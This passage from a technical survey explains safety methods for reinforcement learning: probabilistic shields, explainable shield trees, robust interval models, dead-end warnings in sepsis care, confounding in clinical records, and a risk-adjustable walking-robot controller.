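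Seo and colleagues calibrated on familiar runs, whereas Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on hazardous actions. Their guarantee therefore limits missed hazards, which is closer to what a safety case needs. A new hazard has at most a 2% chance of passing the filter if it is exchangeable with the calibration hazards. Calibrating this way requires labelled hazards, and theirs came from random actions rather than from the planner that the filter would supervise.

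A filter can meet this guarantee overall and still miss many hazards of one kind. The filter on the world model's internal state let through 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those caused by the block. The overall rate stayed low because the filter caught nearly all of the other hazards. It also refused 30% of safe actions. A filter using a separate encoder trained only on safety labels let through 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions. With this filter, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the episodes where this was possible, compared with 39% with the first filter.

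These results come from one simulated maze, but an auditor could test any filter of this type with paired scenes, much as BCOOLER's team used unit tests.

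## Computing and explaining risk from an explicit probability model

If a system has few enough situations, engineers can list them all and write down the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. A computer can then calculate the probability of an accident directly. A limit on this probability keeps its meaning when the engineers update the model, unlike the limits used by filters on learned world models.

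A Markov decision process (MDP) lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next states for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Engineers mark some states as unsafe, and probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of reaching one of them. PRISM and Storm are widely used programs for this.

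### A ramp with four states

In a simple model of the warehouse ramp, with invented numbers, the robot is in the middle of the ramp, at its edge, at the top, or on the floor after a fall. The trip ends when the robot reaches the top or falls.

| State | Action | Next state | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | drive slowly | top 90%, edge 10% | 1.1% |
| Middle | drive fast | top 50%, edge 50% | 5.5% |
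| Edge | steer back | middle 90%, fallen 10% | 11% |
| Edge | push on | top 70%, fallen 30% | 30% |

The last column follows from the other three. The risk of an action is the average risk of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the risk of a state is that of its safest action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′)

risk(s) = min over actions of risk(s, a)

Value iteration starts with a risk of 1 for the fallen state and 0 for the others, then applies the two formulas repeatedly. The first round gives the edge a risk of 0.1, because steering back fails with probability 0.1. The second gives the middle a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the third raises the edge's risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. After n rounds, each value is the lowest achievable probability of a fall within n steps. The values converge to about 0.110 for the edge and 0.011 for the middle.

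The formulas are a form of Bellman's equation. Unlike step-by-step CVaR, they give the correct probability of a fall over the whole trip, because that probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise.

A shield uses these figures to block actions. With a limit of 5%, the robot may drive slowly but not fast in the middle of the ramp. At the edge, both actions exceed the limit, so a common rule is to allow only the safer one, which is steering back.

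*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning in a strict form that tolerates no risk. It says the main downside is that the method needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) allowed small risks and calculated them only for the part of the model that matters for safety. Its shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer practice runs in Pac-Man and a service-robot task.

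### A limit on each action does not limit the total

The 5.5% risk for driving fast assumes that the robot takes the safest action at every later step. With a limit of 6%, the shield allows driving fast whenever the robot is in the middle of the ramp, including after it returns from the edge. A robot that always drives fast there falls on 9.1% of trips, even though the shield allows every action it takes.

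An operator who counted 9 falls in 100 trips might mistakenly conclude that the model was wrong, because the calculated figure is a minimum over possible actions and does not predict how often this policy falls. To predict the count, an engineer has to fix the action that the policy takes in each state and repeat the calculation without the minimum.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can solve this problem completely. In their example, an agent is sent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a harmful one that always causes an accident, and the probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one state meets this limit, while a policy that chooses it in both always causes an accident. Because the agent reaches only one of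 the states in each run, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other. Any shield must therefore either block some safe policies or allow the unsafe one.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on the paths not taken, and in their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on those paths and allowed no more than a strict shield would. A third kind starts as a strict shield and adds permissions from a log of past decisions, as long as the worst policy they would allow stays within the limit. It guarantees safety and was much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, but it can require a very large log.

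### From a lookup table to three levels of trees

A correct shield can still be unreadable because it is usually a lookup table that lists the allowed actions for each state without giving reasons. The table for one simulated motorway has 232,216 entries. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) explain such tables with decision trees, which classify a state through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features.

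A single tree for the whole shield tends to be large because each of its leaves must give a set of allowed actions. With five actions, there are 31 possible sets, whereas a policy that picks one action per state needs only five labels. Two situations that differ only in whether the car may accelerate need separate leaves. Rieder and colleagues therefore divide the explanation into three levels:

- The Level 1 tree sorts all states into four classes. In a safe state, every action is within the limit. In a critical state, only some are. In a dangerous state, none are, although no accident has happened yet. In an unsafe state, the accident has happened. On the ramp with a limit of 5%, these are the top, the middle, the edge and the fallen state.
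- A Level 2 tree covers the states in one leaf of the Level 1 tree and gives the allowed actions for each.
- A Level 3 tree explains why the shield blocked a particular action. It shows the most probable paths from that action to an accident, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, and adds paths until their total probability exceeds the limit.

For driving fast on the ramp, the most probable path to a fall goes from the middle to the edge and then to the fall, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, which only equals the limit. The next most probable path returns to the middle once before the fall and has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45%. Together, the two paths have a probability of 5.45%, which exceeds the limit and justifies blocking the action.

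Rieder and colleagues give the example of a car at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. At less than 5 metres, the car may only brake. If it kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

### Tree sizes, readers and crashes

The experiments used simulated motorways, a taxiing aircraft and a grid of slippery ice with holes. The table gives the number of entries in the shield's lookup table and the number of nodes in the trees, which for Level 2 is an average over several trees.

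| Task | Lookup table | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree. The hierarchy helps a great deal in the two tasks with variable speed but hardly at all in the two with fixed speed. Some trees are also much larger than the average. In the task with two lanes and variable speed, one Level 2 tree had 81 nodes.

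The Level 1 tree assigns every state to the correct class, so its explanation always matches the shield. Its size depends on the questions available for splitting the states. Rieder and colleagues wrote useful ones by hand, including questions about the distance to the nearest hole and the distance left before the car must react. On the ice grids, the trees were small when holes covered about 4% of the area but larger at 20%, because holes close together make critical and dangerous states harder to tell apart. One more handwritten question would have made the three-lane tree much smaller, but writing it requires more knowledge of the task.

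Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in a tree and left a user study to future work. Smaller trees are probably easier to follow, but nobody has yet tested whether these trees help an operator predict the shield's decisions or notice a mistake in the shield sooner.

The safety results were good where the model was accurate. On the ice, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal, while an agent trained without a shield stayed near the start to avoid the holes. Neither was compared with a policy trained to withstand disturbances. On the three-lane motorway with variable speed, the limit was zero, so the shield should have prevented every crash. A few still occurred during training because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

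### A sepsis model built from patient records

Intensive care has no simulator to supply the probabilities, so they have to come from patient records. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds an MDP from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, described each block by 47 measurements and grouped similar blocks. The resulting model has 716 states, including survival and death. As in the model that Festor and colleagues used, the actions are 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, with five dose levels for each. Each transition probability is the share of past cases in which that transition occurred. If doctors gave a treatment 50 times in one state and the patient then moved to a particular other state 10 times, the probability is 0.2.

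Some treatments were too rare in a given state for this to work. Where the records held 20 or fewer cases, Choudhary and colleagues replaced the treatment's probabilities with the average over the more common treatments in that state. As a result, a treatment that doctors avoided because it is dangerous looks no worse in the model than an average one, and poor policies can score well. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% in the model, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy, while the best possible policy reaches 88%.

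*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) translates this MDP into PRISM's language and analyses it with COOL-MC, a tool that runs Storm and adds methods for explaining neural-network policies. COOL-MC also labels states by their measurements, so a query can refer to a "high organ-failure score" (the top quarter of values) instead of a list of state numbers.

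The first queries concerned what any policy could achieve in the model:

| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival, best policy | 87.5% |
| Survival, worst policy | 63.3% |
| Survival without ever having a high organ-failure score, best policy | 46.7% |
| Having a high organ-failure score at some point, lowest possible | 44.3% |
| Having low blood pressure at some point, lowest possible | 52.7% |
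| Death without ever having a high organ-failure score, lowest possible | 5.0% |

Gross describes organ failure as largely unavoidable, but the 44.3% includes patients who already had a high score when they arrived. The 5.0% might come from a policy that no doctor would want, since a policy can reduce deaths without organ failure by letting patients develop organ failure before they die.

Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy and continued its training with a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The network matched the best possible survival rate, as expected from this training. Its advantage is that it takes the 47 measurements as input, so it could in principle be used for patients who don't fit any of the model's groups exactly.

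COOL-MC analyses the network by fixing its action in each state and building only the part of the model that the policy can reach. This kept all 717 states (the translation had added a starting state) but reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045. For larger models, such a reduction could make an otherwise infeasible calculation possible. In this model, about 22% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, 54% at some point receive the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors, and 10% receive the maximum of both.

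COOL-MC also tested which measurements the network relies on. It disconnected one input at a time and recalculated the survival probability, which fell most without the fluid dose of the previous four hours. A second test shuffled one input at a time between states and recorded how much the network's choices changed. The previous dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states, a reliance that a survival rate alone would not have revealed. Gross suspects that the network mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which could fail for patients unlike those in the records.

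The network may instead use the previous dose mainly to recognise which state it is in, since it was trained on only about 700 fixed sets of measurements, one per state. That would be less worrying, but either way the finding gives clinicians something specific to investigate. It does not show whether the treatments are right, and both Gross and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to guide medical practice.

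### Searching for failures that the model misses

Robots and insulin pumps produce continuous measurements, which engineers must simplify before they can use a model checker. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model as a first check and as a guide to where further failures might be.

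The method groups the states in a policy's recorded runs and draws a graph of how often the policy moves between groups. Each group has a readable description and a risk estimate from a neural network. The model checker Storm then checks whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without passing through a risky group. If it isn't, Storm returns a path that an engineer can follow on the graph.

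If Storm finds no problem, a search begins from the recorded states with the highest risk. It follows the policy in the simulator and uses disagreement among five networks to estimate whether a situation is familiar. If the situation is familiar, the search alters the state in a direction where the policy's value estimates are poor. It counts a violation when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

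Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task. The search found 94 and 86 in the navigation tasks. In the insulin task, a competing search method found more violations, but they were much closer to the recorded data.

Le and colleagues then added to the navigation policies a shield that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm's formal check no longer found any violations, so an engineer who relied on it alone would have approved both policies. The search still found 63 violations in one and 57 in the other.

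The graph's accuracy may explain part of this gap. It gave the policy's actual action in over 83% of groups in one navigation task, but in 51% in the other and only 37% in the insulin task. The search also relies on the risk network that controls the shield to estimate violations, so both would miss a danger that the network doesn't recognise. Some of the altered states may also never occur in practice.

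### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Model checking adds negligible error, so the accuracy of the result depends on the table. Suppose the 10% chance of falling while steering back from the ramp's edge comes from 2 falls in 20 attempts. A standard 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 1% to 32%. If the other numbers are right, the risk of driving fast then ranges from 0.7% to 15%, although the original calculation gave exactly 5.5%.

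One response is to put the intervals into the model and calculate the worst case. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the controller chooses actions and an opponent chooses the probabilities from the allowed range. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields this way from sampled transitions. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen level of confidence, the shield keeps the agent safe during and after training. In its experiments, shields that used single estimates instead of intervals sometimes violated the safety requirement. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields the same way from a fixed dataset, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts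 the shield while the model is being learned.

A worst-case shield is too cautious where data are scarce. On the ramp, it would block driving fast even with a limit of 10%. At the edge, it would make the robot push on, with a risk of 30%, because the worst-case risk of steering back is 34%. The best estimate for steering back is only 11%, so the robot would probably fall more often. With 20 falls in 200 attempts at steering back, the interval for that risk shrinks to about 6–15%. The shield would then select steering back again, and the worst-case risk of driving fast would drop to 8.2%, below the 10% limit.

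Large models make this harder because all the intervals have to be right at once. The sepsis model has 112,821 transitions. One simple way to be 95% sure that every interval is right is to keep each one's chance of error below one in two million. For a treatment with 20 recorded cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, then gives an interval of plus or minus 62 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Sharper methods would narrow it, but 20 cases contain little information.

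The calculation also usually assumes that the opponent can choose the probabilities in each state independently. If wind from the left makes one side of the ramp dangerous and wind from the right makes the other side dangerous, the worst case has wind blowing from both directions at once. Suilen and colleagues explain that the model can include dependencies between states, but that these affect how hard the model is to solve.

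Intervals also don't help if the states are too coarse. Suppose the ramp is wet half the time, and steering back fails in 18% of attempts when it is wet and 2% when it is dry. A model that doesn't include moisture will estimate a 10% failure rate. More data narrows the interval around 10%, which is wrong in both conditions. The sepsis records could contain a more dangerous version of this problem. If doctors gave the strongest treatments to patients who were sicker in ways that the 47 measurements don't capture, those treatments will look harmful, much as cooling appeared to heat the rooms in the hotel's logs.

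Engineers can fix the ramp model by adding moisture to the state. This doubles the number of states and leaves each with about half as much data, so the intervals widen again.

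## Warning of irrecoverable states in intensive care

A policy needs good estimates for all 25 sepsis treatments to prescribe the best one, but many of them appear only rarely in hospital records. Recognising that one treatment usually ends badly takes less data. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a warning system based on this idea. Its method, dead-end discovery, estimates the risk of each treatment and flags the dangerous ones, but leaves the choice to the doctors.

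A dead-end is a state in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Death may come many hours later, and the records don't show when it became unavoidable. The method has to infer this from the outcomes of thousands of intensive care stays.

### One network for death and one for recovery

The first network learns from a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, without discounting. The return of a stay is then −1 or 0, so the average return is minus the probability of death. This would no longer hold with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, because a certain death 50 steps away would give a return of about −0.61 instead of −1.

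Training uses Bellman's equation and assumes the best available treatment at every later step. The network's value Q_D for giving treatment a in state s therefore stands for the lowest achievable probability of death:

−Q_D(s, a) = F_D + P_D + M_D

F_D is the probability that the patient dies at the next step, P_D is the probability of entering a dead-end, and M_D is the probability of dying later from a state that was not a dead-end. Suppose a treatment kills 10% of patients immediately and sends 20% into a dead-end. The other 70% reach a state where one in ten dies even with the best care. The minimum probability of death is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Only a dead-end has a value of −1 for every treatment.

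The second network learns from a reward of +1 for recovery, so its value is the highest achievable probability of recovery, here 63%. Every stay ends in death or recovery, so the second network would be redundant if both were exact. In practice both make errors, and because they are trained separately, their errors differ somewhat. The method raises a flag only when both values are below their thresholds.

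Fatemi and colleagues also prove a rule for limiting an existing policy. If the policy never chooses a treatment more often than the highest probability of recovery after that treatment, then a treatment that leads to death or a dead-end at least 80% of the time is chosen at most 20% of the time. The proof applies to exact values, but their networks estimate these probabilities from records. COOL-MC, which Gross used on sepsis policies, calculates such probabilities from an explicit model.

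The estimates are not calibrated probabilities. Each training batch of 64 steps includes two extra steps from the ends of fatal stays, which makes death look more common than it is. The best of 25 noisy estimates, however, is usually too optimistic, so the method judges a patient's overall state by the median value across the 25 treatments.

Like the risk figures for the warehouse ramp, this estimate is a minimum. Fewer deaths than the minimum show that it was too high, but more deaths don't show that it was too low, because care may have fallen short of the best possible.

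### Flags in one hospital's records

Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients from a Boston hospital, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, with 44 measurements and the same 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors as the sepsis models described earlier. A separate network summarised the patient's history as a state. A red flag required a value of −0.25 or lower from the death network and 0.75 or lower from the recovery network. The team chose these thresholds by comparing the values of survivors and non-survivors.

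In the test set, 24 hours before the end of the stay, both networks flagged the current treatment of 12.2% of the patients who later died and 0.6% of those who survived. If these rates applied to all 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors in the test set, about 34 of the 50 flagged patients would have died. That accuracy is useful, but the networks missed most deaths. Even four hours before the end, they flagged the treatment of only 20% of the dying patients. The rates also depend on hindsight, since clinicians don't know when a stay has 24 hours left, and a patient has many chances to trigger a false alarm over a whole stay.

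Some of the deaths in these records occurred after life support was disconnected or the patient asked to stop treatment, so the networks partly learn to predict decisions to stop treatment. If a hospital used the flags to make those decisions, the resulting deaths would make the flags appear correct. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to withhold treatment.

### Adding a distribution and a penalty

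Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both networks with implicit quantile networks, which learn the whole return distribution. They call the result DistDeD. For each treatment, it works as follows:

1. Each network produces 1,000 sample returns, between −1 and 0 for death and between 0 and 1 for recovery.
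2. The computer sorts each set and averages the lowest fraction α. At α = 0.35, this is the mean of the lowest 350 samples, which estimates the CVaR.
3. If the CVaR is at or below −0.5 for death and 0.5 for recovery, the system advises against the treatment. If the medians across all 25 treatments are below these thresholds, it flags the patient's state.

They also added a penalty from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed records. During training, the penalty lowers the estimated values of all treatments in a state and raises the value of the one the doctors gave. Treatments that are rare in the data end up with lower values, so a chance overestimate is less likely to make them look safe. Killian and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight of 0.035, and DistDeD did worse than the original method with weights above 0.2.

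The penalty makes a flag harder to interpret, because a low value can mean either that a treatment is dangerous or that doctors seldom use it. DistDeD combines noise and missing knowledge in one number, whereas Depeweg and colleagues separated them so that an operator could respond to each differently.

### Ten hours earlier, with more false alarms

The main test used data from 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, and included 42 measurements in hourly steps. The team used 75% of the patients for training, 5% for validation and 20% for testing. The test group included 167 deaths. On average, DistDeD raised its first warning about 10 hours earlier than the original method.

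This average doesn't compare the two methods at the same rate of false alarms. The original used thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, and DistDeD used −0.5 and 0.5 with a range of values for α. Because a system that flags nearly everyone will also flag them early, the next table gives the share of patients flagged at any time during their stay. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of patients in each group.

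| Method | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.3 | 84% | 46% | 22% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

In the whole test set, 13.5% of patients died. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing from a flag at α = 0.05, although the system flags 95% of the patients who died. At α = 1, DistDeD looks much better. It flagged 29 more of the patients who died than the original method did, and patients flagged by either method were about equally likely to die.

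At α = 0.1, five out of six flagged patients survived, so by definition they were never in a dead-end. The flags are better understood as warnings of raised risk than as findings that a patient is beyond help.

The area under the ROC curve is a fairer comparison because it covers all thresholds. Here it is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died looked worse, at the most alarming point of their stay, than a randomly chosen survivor did at theirs, so guessing would give 0.5.

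| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.663 (original) | 0.769 |
| Distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 (DistDeD) |

The paper claims 20% better detection because DistDeD's area is about 20% larger than the original's. With 167 deaths, each area has a standard error of about 0.02 by a common approximation. The original is clearly the worst of the four, but the order of the other three is uncertain. The paper describes the areas for the distributional versions inconsistently, once as an average over values of α and once as the best value.

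The area under the curve doesn't measure lead time either, because a flag one hour before death counts as much as a flag two days before. A more useful figure for a ward would be the share of deaths flagged at least 12 hours ahead, for example, at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### What CVaR can add to a binary outcome

The return of a stay is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of death, the correct CVaR is therefore −min(1, p/α), the same capped and rescaled probability as for a robot that either falls or does not. If the networks were exact, CVaR could never rank patients better than the mean, and for small α it would rank them worse, because all patients with a risk of death of α or more would be tied.

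Changing α would only move the threshold. A CVaR of −0.5 or lower means that p is at least α/2, so α = 0.1 flags patients with a risk of 5% or more, and α = 1 flags those with a risk of 50% or more. The recovery network's threshold of 0.5 also gives a 50% cut-off. Because a smaller α lowers the cut-off, false alarms increase steeply as α falls.

The two methods can be compared directly at α = 0.3, where DistDeD's cut-off of p = 15% is equivalent to the original's threshold of −0.15. If their networks were exact, both methods would flag the same patients. In the study, DistDeD flagged 84% of patients who died and 46% of survivors at this setting, while the original flagged 41% and 11%. This difference must come from what the networks learned.

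This argument rests on the definitions, but several results support it. Adding only the penalty, with no distribution and no CVaR, raised the area from 0.663 to 0.769, more than four fifths of the total gain. Killian and colleagues also report that DistDeD beat the original at every α they tried, up to α = 1, which is the plain mean. Trained on a tenth of the data, DistDeD still reached 0.685, slightly above the original trained on all of it.

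The distribution and the penalty each achieve most of the improvement alone, and combining them adds little, so they may correct the same problem, perhaps the overestimation of rarely used treatments. Part of the gain may also come from tuning. The team ran 100 optimisation trials to choose the quantile networks' settings, while the original method's layer sizes, learning rate and thresholds match those of the 2021 study, which used different data.

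CVaR could still have affected the ranking in practice. The true distribution has all its weight at −1 and 0, but a small network produces a smoother one that includes returns no patient can have, such as −0.4. The lower tail of that approximation might contain useful information about the network's errors, but the definition of CVaR does not guarantee this, so it would need a separate test.

CVaR also changes the meaning of −1, which marks a dead-end in the original method. At α = 0.1, DistDeD assigns this value to any patient with at least a 10% risk of death. The rule for limiting policies would then forbid all 25 treatments for a patient whose lowest achievable risk is 10%, even though such a patient will probably survive with good care.

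The distribution would be more useful if, for example, survival with lasting kidney failure had a return of −0.4. Two treatments could then have the same average return but very different tails. Killian and colleagues list the restriction to binary outcomes as one limitation of their method.

### Separate risk and utility in driving

SafeDQN also learns risk separately, but uses it to control a simulated car. In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) trained one network to estimate utility, which rewards speed and reaching the destination, and another to estimate the risk of future crashes. A factor λ sets how heavily risk counts against utility. During training, λ rises when the crash rate is above the permitted level and falls when it is below, so nobody has to choose it by hand.

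An engineer can inspect the risk estimate for each manoeuvre and see which nearby cars affected it most. Risk and utility are not fully separated, though, because utility also includes a penalty of 100 for a crash. The utility network also assumes that the car will later take the most rewarding actions, while the risk network assumes it will take the safest, so a manoeuvre can look fast and safe even when no single way of driving afterwards would make it both. SafeDQN discounts costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, so its risk estimate is lower the further away a crash is and is not a plain probability.

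The selected SafeDQN policies had no crashes in five of six traffic scenarios, but crashed in 18% of runs in the sixth, a busy highway. PPO, a standard method without a separate risk estimate, crashed in 2–20% of runs but earned much higher returns on the roundabout (118 against 44). Schmidt and colleagues considered only versions from the safest part of each training run, so the crash rates describe selected policies.

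Schmidt and colleagues also checked the risk estimates. The network rated as high-risk 81–96% of the actions that led directly to a crash. On the busy highway, only 21% of the actions it rated as high-risk led directly to a crash, compared with 88–98% elsewhere. The check used data from the training buffer and counted only crashes at the very next step, so it doesn't show how well the network warns in advance. DistDeD's test was harder in this respect because it used new patients and outcomes many hours away. But Schmidt and colleagues could run their policies and count crashes, which nobody can do with hospital records.

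### When sicker patients get stronger drugs

A warning about a patient's state can be useful as a forecast even if it only reflects how ill the patient is. A warning about a treatment also implies that another would be better, and hospital records can be misleading about that. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a doctor may act on intuition or private information missing from the chart. If this information also predicts the outcome, the records mix the effect of the treatment with the reason for giving it, which is called confounding.

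Take 100 patients with identical charts, in an invented example. Half of them are sicker in a way that only the doctor can see.

| Group | With drug: patients, risk of death | Without drug: patients, risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 40, 30% | 10, 40% |
| Less sick | 10, 5% | 40, 10% |
| All | 50, 25% | 50, 16% |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, but patients who receive it die more often overall. A network given only the charts would wrongly flag the drug as dangerous, and data from more patients would make it more confident in that error.

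Fatemi and colleagues' analysis is open to this problem. They followed 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around their first flag and found that the estimated values changed direction 4 to 8 hours earlier, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. They suggest that the treatments may have contributed to the decline, and that better treatments were available. But doctors might also have increased the doses because they saw the patients getting worse. The two groups had similar severity scores beforehand, which rules out some differences between them but not those the charts didn't record. Fatemi and colleagues leave the causal question to future work, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments.

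*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a misleading result can look. The study trained policies for choosing blood-thinning drugs on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048), and by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) with an added penalty for early deterioration. A standard check for unmeasured confounding also suggested that the second result was very robust.

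Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information that contained no treatments, and subtracted the prediction from the reward, leaving how much better or worse the patient did than expected. After the same correction for early deterioration, the advantage fell by about 75%, to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The original reward had partly measured how ill patients were on arrival, which the standard check was not designed to detect. Rhee calls the correction a stress test and estimates that it could also remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the fall.

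Rhee also found that value estimates read directly from a policy's own network were 5 to 131 times larger than those from a separate evaluation. Dead-end discovery also reads its risk figures directly from its networks, so those figures need checking against outcomes before anyone treats them as probabilities.

When the missing information cannot be obtained, an analyst can at least report a range of policy values. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes choosing a limit on how strongly hidden factors could affect treatment and outcome, then calculating every policy value compatible with that limit. In the drug example, a high enough limit would produce a range that includes both harm and benefit, in which case the system should not flag the drug.

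Keeping a policy close to recorded treatments does not remove confounding from the data. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, kept a sepsis policy within familiar states and treatments and estimated, from past records alone, that mortality would be 78% lower than under the doctors' treatment. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that conservative learning methods cannot correct confounding in the data, although they limit extrapolation beyond it. DistDeD's penalty has the same limitation.

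### From records to trials

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy in six stages: a clinically sensible formulation of the problem, data that can support the comparison, estimates of the policy's value, stress tests, prospective studies, and monitoring after deployment. The published results for dead-end discovery are mainly estimates of value, with a few stress tests such as training on less data. Whether the data can support the comparison remains unresolved because of confounding.

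Both studies also used patients from the same hospital over overlapping periods, so the second doesn't show that the method works elsewhere. Many studies lack this kind of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a review of 21 studies of AI in cardiovascular intensive care, about three quarters of which had no external validation.

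Even a test at another hospital can miss a fault if it processes data in the same way as training did. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* describes a simulated trial in which policies trained on fixed time steps adapted poorly to the irregular timing of real decisions. Standard evaluation on records divided into the same steps did not reveal this problem. Dead-end discovery and DistDeD also used fixed steps, of four hours and one hour respectively.

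Research on vasopressin, a drug for septic shock, shows how a policy learned from patient records can lead to a stronger test. Doctors usually add vasopressin when the dose of another drug, norepinephrine, is already high. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that a reinforcement-learning study called OVISS favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians judging such studies, urges caution because OVISS found a larger survival benefit than earlier trials suggest. In those trials, the relative risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

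The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomised comparison of hospitals' use of a low threshold (0.1) and a high one (0.4) for starting vasopressin. Random assignment prevents doctors' hidden reasons from determining which strategy a patient's hospital follows. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps, but it will not validate the OVISS policy, which adapts to each patient.

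A warning system could begin with a silent trial, in which its flags are hidden from doctors. This would show how many false alarms a ward should expect per day and how early the correct warnings come. Once doctors see the flags, the same counts become hard to interpret, because a flagged patient who survives may have been a false alarm or may have been saved by the warning. To find out whether the warnings save lives, a hospital would have to show them for some randomly chosen patients or wards and compare death rates with the rest.

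## A walking robot with an adjustable attitude to risk

A walking robot picks new joint positions many times a second, so an operator cannot weigh the risk of each choice the way a doctor can weigh a warning before choosing a treatment. The operator can, however, decide in advance how much risk the robot should take. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a controller with a single number that sets this level of risk. The operator can change the number while the robot walks.

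The policy receives this number, β, along with the commanded speed, measurements of the robot's movement and a height map of the nearby ground. During training in simulation, β took random values between −1.5 and 1.5, so one network learned the whole range of behaviour. In the paper's formulas, positive values mean caution, 0 is neutral and negative values mean boldness.

### From predicted returns to a policy

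A second network, the critic, predicts the return distribution for the robot's current situation. It outputs a set of equally likely returns, as QR-DQN does. The reward is mainly for following the speed command, with a bonus for staying "alive" and penalties for collisions and energy use.

To train the critic, the computer records a stretch of walking and takes the critic's predicted returns for the last moment. It then works backwards, discounting these values and adding the reward at each step. Ignoring discounting, if the last predictions are −10 and 10 and the robot earned 1 at each of the two steps before, the targets two steps earlier are −8 and 12. Training moves the critic's predictions for that earlier moment towards these targets. Over many recorded stretches, the predictions should spread out to match the variety of outcomes.

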